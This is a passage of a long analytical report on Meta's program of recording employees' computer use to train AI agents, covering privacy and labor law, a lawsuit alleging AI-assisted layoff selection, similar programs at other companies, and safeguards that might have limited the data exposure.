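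Notice is also the main obstacle for Meta's employees. In *TBG Insurance Services v. Superior Court* (2002), an appeals court held that an executive had no reasonable expectation of privacy in a home computer his employer had provided, because he had signed a policy that allowed the company to monitor it. Most Meta employees have presumably accepted a similar policy, and they received the April memos.

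*Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009) shows that employees can have an expectation of privacy at work and still lose a privacy claim. The director of a home for abused children hid a camera in an office because somebody had been using a computer there at night to view pornography. The two women who worked in the office sued. The California Supreme Court agreed that the camera had intruded on their privacy, but it did not consider the intrusion serious enough to support their claim. The director had switched the camera on only after hours, had never recorded the women, and had been trying to protect the children.

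MCI differs on almost all of those points. It recorded people for hours a day over about two months, and its purpose was commercial. Less intrusive methods, such as recording volunteers, were available. But Meta told people about the recording, which the director did not, so a claim about ordinary keystrokes in work software would probably fail at the second step. An employee would have a better claim over anything the tool collected without notice, and perhaps over private conversations that Meta left open to the whole company after describing the data as tightly controlled.

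The husband who emailed his wife could argue that he had no notice. A court might answer that people who send an email take the risk that someone other than the recipient will see it. That reasoning is more convincing when the recipient shows the email to a friend than when her employer's software copies it.

### Rules that lawmakers weakened or rejected

Employers and unions fought over California's regulations before they took effect. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), objected that the draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. After strong pushback from industry, CalPrivacy's board unanimously adopted a pared-down version in July 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules*, 2025). Labor and privacy groups called the weakened draft "a profound lost opportunity, especially for workers" in EPIC's *Coalition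 Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment*.

CalChamber had a reasonable point about authority, since an agency can only carry out the law that voters and legislators gave it. But the unions were right about the effect on people like Meta's employees, because the deleted language on generative models was the part of the draft that dealt most directly with using personal data to train AI.

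The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required employers to notify workers about automated systems that make decisions about them, and barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. Supporters argued that a person should make decisions that can lead to someone losing their job. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He shared the concern about harm to workers but objected that the notice requirements were unfocused and would cover even harmless tools, and he pointed to CalPrivacy's new regulations as an alternative.

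The bill would not have stopped MCI, which collected training data and made no decisions about employees. Assembly Bill 1221, by Isaac Bryan, came closer because it covered surveillance tools themselves and would have required employers to give written notice 30 days before introducing one. Assembly Bill 1331, by Sade Elhawary, would have restricted surveillance in places such as bathrooms and break rooms. Neither became law in 2025.

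Senator Bob Casey and two colleagues introduced the Stop Spying Bosses Act in 2023. It would have required employers to disclose their surveillance, restricted practices such as collecting sensitive data about off-duty workers, and created an office in the Department of Labor to enforce the rules. The bill expired without a floor vote. Its disclosure rules might have forced Meta to describe the tool more fully in April, but Meta could still have recorded employees' ordinary work without their permission.

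## The layoffs lawsuit and workers' rights to object

On 13 July 2026, 26 anonymous current and former Meta employees sued the company in federal court in northern California. They alleged that Meta had used AI systems to choose whom to lay off in May, that the systems' inputs included keystroke and activity data, and that this had penalized people who took medical or family leave. If they are right about the data, Meta broke its promise not to use MCI data to assess anyone. Meta denies that AI selected anyone for layoff. At the latest reported hearing, in August, the judge was not persuaded that the employees were likely to win.

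### What the employees allege

All 26 plaintiffs had taken or sought protected leave, or asked for a disability accommodation, in the two years before the layoffs. Ortutay and Olson (2026) reported in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* that about half had taken leave for pregnancy or caregiving. The complaint contains 21 claims under federal laws on family leave, disability, and sex and pregnancy discrimination, and under the laws of six states and the District of Columbia.

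The plaintiffs allege that Meta used a "constellation" of internal systems to score and rank employees. Finet, in *Meta Faces First AI‑Driven Layoff Lawsuit Over Medical and Family Leave Bias*, lists them:

- Metamate, an AI assistant
- "second brain" agents trained on an employee's messages and documents
- productivity scores based on keystrokes, mouse use, screens, browser history and email
- dashboards showing how many tokens each person consumed (the units of text that an AI model reads and writes)
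- AI-assisted performance reviews

Such scores could penalize employees for taking leave. Suppose Meta ranks recruiters by how many interviews they arrange in 26 weeks. The recruiter from the earlier example arranges ten a week but is on leave for 12 weeks, so her total is 140. A colleague who arranges eight a week without a break reaches 208. The first recruiter works faster but ranks lower, even though the program has no information about her leave. Dividing each total by the weeks worked would correct this. The plaintiffs allege that Meta made no such correction and did not flag for human review the employees who had taken leave.

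Some of the plaintiffs' allegations don't involve software. One plaintiff's manager allegedly warned him that applying for leave "will definitely" lead to his dismissal, then offered him a favorable performance letter if he dropped the application, according to Human Resources Director's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*. If true, this would be strong evidence of unlawful pressure. But it is at least as consistent with Meta's position that people made the layoff decisions as with the theory that AI did.

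### What they say about MCI

The plaintiffs describe a monitoring program across the workforce that Meta "later announced internally" as MCI. They say it captured keystrokes, screen content, browser history, messages and email, and in some cases voice, video and location. Meta's descriptions did not mention audio. If the plaintiffs are right, audio recordings might explain the "transcriptions" in the tables exposed in June, and people whose calls Meta recorded would have a stronger claim under California's all-party consent rule.

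The plaintiffs also allege that an engineer announced the program in a little-noticed post in a secondary group, and that some teams never saw a consent prompt. Their most serious allegation, which HR Grapevine's *'Penalized'* (2026) quotes, is that "these captured data are the inputs" to the layoff selection.

The timing makes this hard to believe of MCI itself. If the recording began when Meta announced it in April, the company had at most a month of data before the layoffs on 20 May, and less when it drew up its list. Someone who took leave in 2025 and was back at work by April would have looked like everyone else in the recordings. MCI could have counted against people who were away that spring, but it can't explain why Meta selected people whose leave had ended before the recording began.

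The plaintiffs may mean that Meta was collecting the data before it gave the program a name. An employee's analysis of the log files suggested that Meta had attached MCI to its existing security software, which might hold older records of activity. If Meta used those records to rank people, that would raise the same problem with leave, but it would not show that Meta had reused its AI training data.

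Meta also told employees that it could not look up an individual's MCI data. If that is true, it could hardly have used the data to score individuals. If the plaintiffs find MCI scores next to employees' names, Meta will have misled its staff about both individual lookups and performance reviews. However, Meta's statement does not rule out reuse, because it could have calculated scores from the raw data before removing the names. There is no public evidence that it did this.

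### Meta's answer and the problem of performance ratings

Linh Doan, a human resources director at Meta, said in a sworn court declaration that business leaders had chosen whom to lay off using neutral criteria: job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialized skills and the efficiency of the reporting structure (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). Doan also said that AI made none of the decisions and that Meta did not select any plaintiff because of leave or disability.

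Past performance ratings are the weak point in this defense. The plaintiffs allege that Meta's review system, Checkpoint, relied mainly on how much employees used AI, and that scores fell after people came back from leave. If so, a manager who chose the lowest-rated members of a team for layoffs would have penalized employees for taking leave, even without consulting any AI. So Doan's account of who made the decisions and the plaintiffs' complaint about their leave could both be true. The law firm Holland & Hart similarly notes in *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't* that human review adds little if a manager simply approves a ranking built on flawed inputs.

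The Family and Medical Leave Act prohibits employers from treating protected leave as a "negative factor" in a layoff, as Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* explains. In *Bachelder v. America West Airlines* (2001), the federal appeals court that covers California held that an employee does not have to prove the employer intended to punish them for taking leave. Meta could still win by showing that it would have laid the employee off even without the leave.

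The plaintiffs also rely on disparate impact, the rule that a neutral practice can be discriminatory if it harms one group more than others and the employer cannot justify it. They argue that women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave, so counting absence as poor performance hurts them more. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still bring them.

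They would need statistics to prove this, and only Meta has the figures. The 26 plaintiffs' own cases don't provide any, because all of them were on the layoff list. For example, if Meta had 80,000 employees, 8,000 of whom had taken leave, and it laid off 8,000 people at random, about 800 of those laid off would have taken leave. If the number was instead 1,600, employees who had taken leave would have faced a 20% chance of dismissal, compared with about 9% for everyone else.

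The plaintiffs also allege that Meta broke rules in California and New York City by not testing its systems for bias, according to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*. The New York City law covers hiring and promotion, so it seems not to apply to layoffs. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, do cover dismissals. They do not strictly require a bias test, but a court can consider whether the employer ran one.

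### What the judge has decided

On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He wrote that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened" and so lacked evidence that Meta had used AI. But he found that they had raised "serious questions going to the merits", which is a lower standard than showing they would probably win.

Orrick reasoned that the plaintiffs could recover lost pay, health insurance and shares later, but that four of them held work visas that Meta sponsored and might have to leave the country within 60 days. According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, he wrote that this would "likely constitute irreparable harm". He ordered Meta to explain by 23 July why it had selected those four.

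At a hearing on 24 August, he said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would have protected their jobs during the dispute. He did not think the evidence showed that they would probably succeed, and he thought their claims were better suited to arbitration, as Miller (2026) reported in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*. Later news coverage does not mention a final ruling on the injunction.

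Meta's employees agree to private arbitration when they are hired. Each plaintiff has to bring a separate claim, and the results are confidential. *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* quotes Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents employees in other cases, as saying that someone who proved a system discriminatory would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees". An arbitrator could therefore find out whether Meta used MCI data in the layoffs without the other people Meta recorded learning the answer.

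### What evidence could settle it

Orrick expects the parties to exchange evidence during arbitration, and wrote that the exchange "will be necessary to test the credibility of Meta's declarants". The plaintiffs also want an independent audit of the inputs to the selection process and the weight Meta gave each input. The auditor would recalculate the scores without the effect of leave and identify any plaintiff whose selection Meta could no longer justify.

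The most useful evidence for the MCI claim would be the files managers had when they chose whom to lay off, and the records of who opened the MCI tables before 20 May. If personnel analysts copied activity data from those tables into a ranking, Meta would find it very hard to show that it had kept its promise. If the files contain only the criteria Doan listed, the MCI claim would probably fail, but the claim about performance ratings could survive. Meta may already have much of this evidence, because Bosworth promised after the June exposure to trace every access to the data.

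The plaintiffs asked Orrick to order Meta to preserve its data. Deleting the recordings now could destroy the best evidence of how Meta used them, though many opponents of MCI would presumably like them deleted.

If the evidence did show reuse, Meta could have broken the law even if the scores were fair to people on leave. California's privacy regulations restrict a company's use of personal data for purposes incompatible with the one it disclosed. Choosing whom to dismiss seems clearly incompatible with a notice that ruled out performance assessment.

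### How the law protects petitions and flyers

The National Labor Relations Act, which both the petition and the flyers cited, protects employees who act together even if they have no union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court held that a company could not fire seven non-union workers who had walked out of a freezing machine shop. Signing a petition against being recorded at work is almost certainly protected too, so Meta could not lawfully discipline an ordinary employee for it.

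The flyers are less straightforward, because employees can generally hand out leaflets in non-working areas during their own time, but an employer may ban all postings on its walls and vending machines. Whether Meta could take the flyers down would therefore depend on whether it usually removes other notices. Employees have six months to file a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, so the deadline for a flyer that Meta removed on 12 May was 12 November 2026.

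Employees who disabled the recorder or kept postponing its installation took a bigger risk. The Act protects strikes, but it generally does not protect employees who stay at work and refuse the parts of the job they dislike. An employee who refuses without acting with or for colleagues usually has no protection under the Act.

It also excludes senior managers, independent contractors and supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline or direct others. An engineering manager who signed the petition would probably not be protected. A contract worker employed by a staffing agency usually would be, and so would an engineer on a work visa.

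MCI also creates a problem because people organize on the laptops it records. If the recruiter emails colleagues about the petition from Gmail, the tool may capture her message. The law forbids employers to spy on organizing or give the impression that they are doing so. Meta could reply that it started MCI before the petition existed and recorded everyone alike, which is a good defense unless managers searched the recordings for organizers. No report has shown that they did, but the June exposure would have given them the opportunity.

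### The labor board since 2025

Human Resources Director's *Meta workers are posting flyers in bathroom stalls* told employers in May that the NLRB had been explicit that using AI to interfere with organizing is illegal, particularly through surveillance. Such interference is still illegal, but the board's prosecutors have dropped their most ambitious position on monitoring. In 2022, then general counsel Jennifer Abruzzo proposed treating intrusive monitoring as presumptively illegal if it would tend to deter a reasonable employee from organizing. Her successor, William Cowen, withdrew that memo in February 2025 through GC 25-05, which also rescinded her guidance on remedies (Perkins Coie, 2026).

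The board had never adopted Abruzzo's presumption, so the law did not change. But employees cannot take these cases to court, and the general counsel decides which ones to prosecute. The general counsel is therefore much less likely than in 2024 to prosecute a complaint that MCI deters organizing simply because it records everything.

Employees who complain together still have basic legal protection. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025, but in February 2026 it ruled that an employer had unlawfully fired people for complaining about their bus routes and other conditions, according to its summary (NLRB, 2026). OnLabor reported that a third member appointed by President Trump joined in August. By custom, the board needs three votes to overturn its own precedents, so larger changes may follow.

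### Bargaining and the British union drive

An American employer has to bargain over surveillance only if a union represents its employees. In a 1997 case about hidden cameras at Colgate-Palmolive, the NLRB held that the company should have bargained with the union before installing them. Keystroke logging would very likely fall under the same rule. No union is known to represent Meta's American office staff, so Meta could introduce MCI by memo, without bargaining.

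If its employees had been unionized, Meta would have had to negotiate in good faith and probably hand over relevant documents, such as the privacy review that the petitioners said nobody had shown them. It could still have imposed the program if the talks reached a deadlock, so an American union has less power over monitoring than a German works council. The petition's signers are far from a majority of Meta's staff, but a union could start with one department.

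In May, some of Meta's employees in Britain were trying to form a union, The Next Web (2026) reported. Google DeepMind's UK staff also voted to unionize that month, to oppose military uses of their work, according to Bansal. There is no sign so far that Meta has recognized a union in Britain.

Union recognition might not give them a say over MCI. British law can force an unwilling employer to bargain with a union, but only over pay, hours and holidays. Meta also did not install the recorder on British laptops, though a union could still raise the capture of messages to American colleagues. If Meta extended the program to Britain, the union could demand extra pay for taking part.

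### Who owns a record of someone's work

Meta owns the code its engineers write because American copyright law gives employers the rights to what employees create as part of their jobs. The path of a cursor is not a creative work, so copyright does not cover it. Meta controls the recordings mainly because they are on its servers. California's privacy law lets the recruiter ask Meta to give her a copy or delete them, but it does not make her the owner either.

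The law distinguishes between what employees make and what they know how to do, so the rule about code may not extend to the clicks that produced it, even though Meta paid for both. California refuses to enforce almost all agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so the recruiter can take her skill at judging candidates to another company. An agent trained on her work would let Meta keep a version of that skill after she left or was dismissed. She would still have the skill, but employers might pay less for it, which would be a loss to her even though nobody had taken her property.

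Actors have already won some protection against a similar loss. Hollywood's main actors' union went on strike in 2023 and got a contract that requires consent and payment for many uses of digital replicas of its members. A 2024 California law also voids certain vague contract terms that let a company use a digital replica of someone's voice or likeness in place of work they would have done in person. Neither covers recordings of office computer use, but the same approach could work for them.

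### Whether employees should be paid for training data

A post on OnLabor about Meta's plan calls this "the hidden wage theft of automation training". That is doubtful as a legal claim, because wage theft means failing to pay wages an employer owes. Meta paid its employees' salaries, and recording them did not obviously add to their hours.

The argument is stronger as a claim about fairness. Meta's employees produced recordings that other developers sometimes pay volunteers for, and nobody had mentioned the recording when the employees agreed to their salaries. Zuckerberg justified using employees by saying that they were smarter than the people Meta could otherwise hire for the tasks. If so, their recordings should be worth more than those of paid volunteers, and the employees should be paid for them too.

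The usual reply, that wages already cover it, is fairly convincing for someone who joins Meta knowing about the program, but less so for existing staff. Employees do write manuals and train new colleagues without a bonus, even when this makes them easier to replace, and employers often change people's duties without a raise. But a manual contains only what its author chose to write down, while MCI recorded almost everything and could contribute to replacing many people at once.

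It would be difficult to work out a fair price for the recordings. One person's recordings add little to a model trained on thousands of people, and Bosworth said that Meta had been collecting too much of the same thing, so paying for each recorded hour might bring most employees very little. A shared bonus, or larger severance payments for people whose jobs the agents take over, would work better because both the value and the harm come from the recordings as a whole. Employees are unlikely to get such terms individually, which is a good argument for bargaining collectively.

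Some employees may already have a small claim that does not depend on who owns the data. California's Labor Code requires employers to reimburse necessary work expenses, and in *Cochran v. Schwan's Home Service* (2014) an appeals court applied this to employees who had to use their own phones for work, even if the calls cost them nothing extra. Employees who worked from home in California could reasonably ask Meta to pay part of their internet bill if MCI used up their allowance.

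## Other companies that train AI on staff work

In August 2026, seven weeks after Meta paused MCI, Elon Musk told SpaceX employees that the company would train its AI model, Grok, on the "sum total" of its information, including their work. "So in a way, it will be trained on you," he said. Hong (2026), in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*, reported that SpaceX had not fully explained what information it would use or how it would handle employees' data. Tech Brew reported that it was also unclear whether employees could opt out.

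SpaceX may not be planning to record anyone. The phrase "sum total" suggests documents, code and messages that the company already has, whereas Meta's MCI made a new record of how people worked. A finished report could teach Grok how SpaceX designs an engine, but it wouldn't show how the engineer found the right setting in the design software. The confidential material at risk also differs from Meta's, because it includes rocket technology, which American export rules restrict sharing with foreigners. SpaceX would therefore have to keep much of its engineering data out of any version of Grok that the public can use.

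In July 2025, Musk's AI company xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, told its tutors, who train Grok, to install a tracking program called Hubstaff, even on their own computers if they had no company laptop. After Business Insider contacted xAI, the company let them wait for a company laptop, The Daily Beast reported. Hubstaff measures productivity, so this was ordinary supervision rather than a precedent for MCI.

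A separate xAI project that year, called Skippy, is a better comparison. xAI asked tutors to record videos of themselves in conversation so that Grok could learn to interpret facial expressions. Business Insider reported that more than 200 employees took part, that some declined, and that the consent form gave xAI perpetual rights to the footage. The tutors knew when the camera was on and could decide what to say, so they had more control over what was recorded than Meta's employees did over months of ordinary work. But the footage showed their faces, which they can't change if it leaks.

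### Contractors who train AI models

Mercor, a San Francisco startup valued at $10 billion, hires contractors to train AI for clients that have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It monitors the contractors' computers with a program called Insightful. *Minimizing Work Fraud While Hyperscaling*, a marketing page from the program's maker, says the monitoring is for billing and for preventing fraud that could cost Mercor up to $9 million a week.

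Contractors sued Mercor in April 2026. One of them, David Bevvino-Berv, alleges that the monitoring program Insightful captured his use of his bank account, health-insurance portals and around 240 other applications. He also says Mercor did not clearly tell him that the program would capture anything beyond his work for the company, according to *Workers Sue $10 Billion AI Startup for Collecting and Exposing Personal Data* (Bindley, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that Mercor shared monitoring data with clients and used recorded job interviews to train AI. Mercor "strongly" disputes the claims, which no court has yet tested.

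Mercor's contractors allege that data collected to check their work went to companies that build AI. In the Meta layoffs lawsuit, employees allege the reverse, that the company used AI training data to assess them. The reported claims against Mercor do not establish that any client trained a model on the contractors' screenshots.

An intruder got into Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March through malware in LiteLLM, an open-source program that Mercor used, and downloaded personal information, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026). Hausfeld, the plaintiffs' law firm, puts the amount at about four terabytes in *Mercor Data Breach* and lists screenshots from contractors' own devices among the data Mercor had centralized. The copy of Mercor's notice that Massachusetts published omits the types of data, so it does not confirm that the intruder took any screenshots.

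Meta knew about this breach when it launched MCI. Bindley reported that by 22 April Meta had paused its work with Mercor and was investigating the supplier's failure to protect workers' data. In a memo dated 21 April, a Meta scientist had made the case for collecting similar data by recording Meta's own employees.

OpenAI has asked contractors for finished work instead of recordings. OpenAI and Handshake AI, a training-data supplier, wanted real documents, spreadsheets, presentations and code from contractors' past or current jobs, each paired with the original request, such as a manager's instruction, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which summarizes a WIRED report. OpenAI preferred work that had taken hours or days. It told contractors to remove personal and confidential information before uploading and offered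 them a ChatGPT-based tool, "Superstar Scrubbing", to help.

According to the OpenAI document that WIRED saw, the purpose is to measure how well models perform on such tasks. This differs from training on the files, although developers use test results to decide what to train next. Outlook Business describes the purpose as both measurement and training.

These contractors can turn down the assignment, and OpenAI hired them for it, so consent and pay are much less of a problem than at Meta. But their former employers and those employers' customers have not agreed. If the recruiter from the earlier examples left Meta and uploaded her old table of candidates with the names removed, the columns might still reveal how Meta ranks applicants. She probably had no right to keep the table, let alone share it. Legal experts cited in the WIRED report warned that OpenAI was relying heavily on contractors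 to judge what is confidential, and that scrubbing can miss details in code or structured data.

### Employees who write down their own jobs

Some Chinese companies are pressing employees to document their procedures and how they make decisions, then transfer this knowledge to AI tools, according to Digital Today, citing an April report in MIT Technology Review. Caixin Global (2026) reported in June that companies want to keep employees' experience and intuition after they leave. Xu Kejia, an intern at a large Chinese tech company, was supposed to write animation scripts but found that her real task was to teach an AI to write with a human feel. This often took longer than writing the scripts herself.

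The best-known tool of this kind, colleague.skill, is meant to reproduce a particular coworker's style and habits in an AI agent. Its developer, Tianyi Zhou, an engineer at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, started it as satire. He said it reflected people's fear of layoffs and the growing demand that they automate themselves. The tool's popularity shows that people reacted strongly to the idea, but not how many companies have replaced anyone with such an agent.

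Employees who describe their own jobs can choose what to leave out, which Meta's employees could not. A recruiter, for example, could write down how she schedules interviews without mentioning how she spots a dishonest reference. A tool that builds an agent from a person's old messages removes that choice and also exposes what other people wrote to them.

| Program | Who provides the data | What the company takes | Can they refuse? | Are they paid for it? | Who else is exposed |
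|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | Meta's US employees | Keystrokes, clicks, screenshots | Not at first | Salary only | Colleagues, job candidates, family |
| SpaceX | Employees | "Sum total" of company information | Unknown | No extra pay announced | Possibly customers and suppliers |
| xAI's Skippy | Tutors | Videos of their faces | Yes | No extra pay reported | Probably few people |
| Mercor | Contractors | Screenshots and app use, allegedly shared with clients | Required for the work | Yes, for the work | Past employers, personal contacts |
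| OpenAI and Handshake AI | Contractors | Files from real jobs | Yes | Yes, as contractors | Past employers and their customers |
| Some Chinese companies | Employees | Procedures and ways of making decisions | Under pressure | No extra pay reported | Colleagues, if the tool uses messages |

MCI was contentious because it continuously recorded employees, who could not refuse, for the declared purpose of training AI. None of the other programs is known to combine these three features.

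### Whether developers need the recordings

In *Meta turns employee behavioral data into a competitive AI resource* (2026), the market research firm EMARKETER says Meta has concluded that synthetic and scraped data are not enough to build useful agents. The firm suggests that Google and Microsoft could follow by turning employees' work into "free training pipelines".

Researchers agree that the data is scarce. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, describe existing collections of computer use as narrow and costly to annotate, and synthetic data as often oversimplified. They got around the shortage without recording anyone's work, by training a model to infer what a person did between two consecutive images of a screen. If a menu is closed in the first image and open in the second, the person probably clicked on it. They applied the model to videos that people had posted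 online and produced more than 53,000 sequences of screens and actions, which improved the agents they tested.

Training on tutorials leaves gaps that MCI could fill. It misses keyboard shortcuts that don't show on the screen. People who make tutorials tend to edit out their mistakes, and nobody posts tutorials about Meta's internal software.

Recording people who have signed up for it would fill most of these gaps. In 2025 Xinyuan Wang and colleagues released OpenCUA, an open project in which recruited annotators recorded about 22,600 computer tasks across more than 200 applications and websites. MCI drew on about the same number of sources. Commercial suppliers offer something similar. OpenTrain AI's *Hire AI Trainers to Scale Your Computer Use Agent Data* advertises people who will demonstrate software in a client's own virtual machines, which are isolated computers simulated in software.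 Demonstrators have no reason to open a personal inbox on a client's virtual machine. The company's claims about the size and skill of its workforce are marketing.

Developers can also train agents by trial and error. They build a copy of an office program, set the agent a task, and reward it when the result is right. The agent does not have to imitate anyone's clicks, but the developer needs realistic tasks and a way to check the results. The requests and finished files that OpenAI asked for would provide both. Tech Brew reports that recording how people do tasks has become a lucrative business because it helps developers build these simulated environments.

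There is good evidence that developers need realistic examples of work, but not that they need to record employees who have not agreed to it. Meta's case is strongest for work that leaves few public traces and that outsiders can't easily reproduce, such as expert coding in its own systems.

The claim about competitive advantage is similarly limited, because competitors can easily hire people to demonstrate ordinary office tasks. Meta also faced a petition, a security investigation and questions from a regulator because it collected the data.

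### Newton's prediction and the stopwatch

In April, Casey Newton predicted in Platformer that Meta would "not be the last company to install MCI-like systems" on workers' devices. He argued that developers had used up the most accessible human writing, so more companies would look for data that only they could get. Tech Brew made a similar prediction about SpaceX in August.

Newton was right about the demand for data, but the cases only partly support his prediction about how companies would collect it. SpaceX is the closest example at a large company, though Musk did not announce any recording software. Google and Microsoft are not publicly known to have installed such software to train AI. The reaction at Meta may have discouraged other companies, or they may be recording employees without announcing it. They could also be getting this data from contractors, which would make Newton's prediction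 wrong about employees but would not mean that fewer people are being watched.

Newton pointed out that Meta's contractors had long worked under much closer monitoring than its employees. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organize, says in *As workplace surveillance grows* (Bussewitz, 2026) that companies tend to test more intrusive data collection on the workers with the least power. The tutors at xAI and the contractors at Mercor fit this pattern, since both groups had monitoring software before Meta's engineers did.

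Newton also compared MCI to Taylorism, named after the American engineer Frederick Taylor, who broke factory jobs into small timed movements to standardize them. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* gives a similar example from 1913, when Henry Ford's supervisors timed workers to a tenth of a second.

Meta's recording most resembles Taylor's methods in how it transfers knowledge from workers to the company. Taylor wanted managers to collect what skilled workers knew and reduce it to rules, so that the company no longer depended on those workers. Meta's plan for agents that "primarily do the work" could have the same effect. But Taylor used his rules to tell the same workers how to do their jobs and how fast, whereas Meta promised not to use the recordings to assess anyone. Training a model on clicks also doesn't produce rules that a manager can read. The Chinese companies that make employees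 write down their procedures are closer to Taylor than Meta is. So are the Amazon warehouses that Newton mentions, where software directs each worker and monitors their pace.

### Whether it concerns every worker

Paul and Sterling reported that Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called for an investigation on the grounds that the case concerns every worker whom AI could replace.

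The range of jobs in these programs supports his view. OpenAI wanted work from people across occupations. RTÉ reports that Scale AI's platform Outlier pays clinicians up to $120 an hour to write questions and rank a model's answers, and that other companies reportedly pay medical fellows up to $450 and senior executives more than $500. These rates suggest that developers expect AI to be useful well beyond software engineering, but they are not a guide to what an hour of passive recording is worth, because they are for concentrated work by experts.

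But an employer can replace its staff without recording them. If Meta trained an agent on recordings of its recruiters and sold it, a company that had never monitored anyone could use it to replace recruiters in Ohio. Those recruiters would have no privacy claim, because nobody had used their data. Ryan is probably right about who has a stake in the outcome, but the investigation he wanted could protect only the people who were recorded.

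More than 600 former employees of Oracle, the software company, signed a letter in April asking for better severance. They claim that Oracle used them to train AI systems and then fired them, Bansal reported. Bansal's report does not describe what data Oracle took, and the company did not respond to a request for comment, so the case is better evidence of how the workers understood their layoffs than of a recording program. Emily Mazo, who studies tech labor at Columbia University, proposes protecting workers from being replaced by automation and giving their elected representatives seats on company boards. Privacy law would not help the recruiters in Ohio, and what Mazo proposes would help them only if their own employer had to adopt it.

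### What research says about monitoring

EMARKETER warned that MCI could hurt morale and make it harder for Meta to keep its staff. Research supports a weaker version of the claim, often made by critics of workplace monitoring, that it damages both trust and performance.

In 2022 Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar combined the results of 70 samples of workers and experimental participants to study electronic monitoring. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, monitoring had a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress, 0.09 with counterproductive behavior such as wasting time or breaking rules, and −0.01 with performance.

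These are small effects. If half of a large group of employees were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored employee was more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. The result for performance is close to zero, which contradicts both the managers who expect monitoring to improve people's work and the critics who expect it to harm it. The four outcomes did not include trust.

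An average can hide large differences between workplaces. One pharmacist told Bussewitz that her managers had tracked the length of her appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients, even though she often needed interpreters. She might have scored better on their measure by giving worse care. In 2023 Daniel Ravid and colleagues analyzed 94 samples with more than 23,000 participants and also found more stress and no evidence of better performance. But employees had more positive attitudes when the monitoring was transparent and less invasive. MCI would do badly by that standard if the log-file analysis is right that it also copied clipboards.

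Both analyses cover monitoring that employers use to supervise people, not to train AI. MCI's effects could be milder for employees who believe Meta's promise about performance reviews, since they have less reason to worry about each mistake. The effects could also be worse, because employees may fear that the AI will learn to do their jobs, which is not usually a concern with warehouse scanners. The protests at Meta don't show which is the case, because the company was also laying people off. A Meta employee in London who was organizing a union also complained about more than monitoring. The employee told Bansal that colleagues had accepted high pay and a chance of layoffs as a fair deal until Meta added "invasive monitoring" and other changes.

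Monitoring might also spoil the training data. A recruiter who knows that the tool records Gmail may answer a sensitive email from her phone, and the model will not learn how she handles it. RTÉ's analysis cites research on platform workers who shifted their resistance to places their employer could not see. A developer that wants to record natural behavior therefore has a practical reason to choose people who don't mind being recorded.

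### Which safeguards would have worked at Meta

In May, Caixin Global (2026) summarized the safeguards experts want for this kind of data: consent, privacy, rights that continue after an employee resigns, and processing on the employee's device. The other programs and Meta's mistakes suggest several more. Each safeguard would have prevented only some of Meta's failures.

Recording only volunteers would have dealt with the complaint that employees had no choice. Fewer people's data would have been exposed, but the tables would have been just as open, and the people the volunteers corresponded with would still have been unprotected.

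Test accounts would have prevented far more. If employees had done their tasks in a virtual machine with invented emails, everyone at Meta could have read the tables without learning about the candidate's operation or the Dublin colleague's hospital scan. This would also have largely avoided the European question. Meta could have kept some realism by combining staged messages with real recordings from software that contains no personal data.

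The easiest improvement is to record only a short list of apps. Leaving out Gmail and chat would have kept most private conversations out of the recordings. Ticong (2026), in *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*, argues that collecting so broadly made the program a greater security risk. If Meta had recorded only the calendar and a few internal tools, employees would have had much less reason to fear that their tax and medical records were in the exposed tables. The limit has to apply to the clipboard too, or text copied from an excluded app could still end up in the data.

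Filtering on the device would remove private details before the recording leaves the laptop. The researcher who put a copy in the wrong place could then have exposed only what had passed the filter. If bulky images caused the complaints about home internet use, discarding most of them on the laptop would have helped with those complaints too. Filters miss things, as the legal experts warned about OpenAI's scrubbing tool, so filtering works better alongside a narrow list than in place of one. An employer that buys its recorder from an outside company should also check where the data goes. Bussewitz reports that researchers at three American universities found common monitoring programs sharing workers' names and email addresses with hundreds of outside companies.

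Short retention limits the damage when a failure occurs. If MCI had been recording since 21 April and Meta had deleted everything after 14 days, the tables would have held about a quarter as much data on 18 June. Meta would have had to delete every copy, including the training examples that researchers made from the recordings, which are the data a developer most wants to keep.

Access logs would have let Meta tell employees within hours whether a colleague had read their messages, though they would not have kept anyone out. Bosworth's promise to trace every access suggests Meta had some logs. An automatic alert whenever somebody outside the project opened a table would have been more useful, because it could have revealed the problem before 18 June if anyone had looked.

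None of these measures would have corrected the wrong permissions. To catch those, Meta could have run a daily test that used the account of an ordinary employee with no role in MCI to try to open every table derived from the recordings. The test would probably have found the exposure within a day after the exposure began. It would also have shown on 19 June that the first fix had failed, three days before an engineer warned the company.
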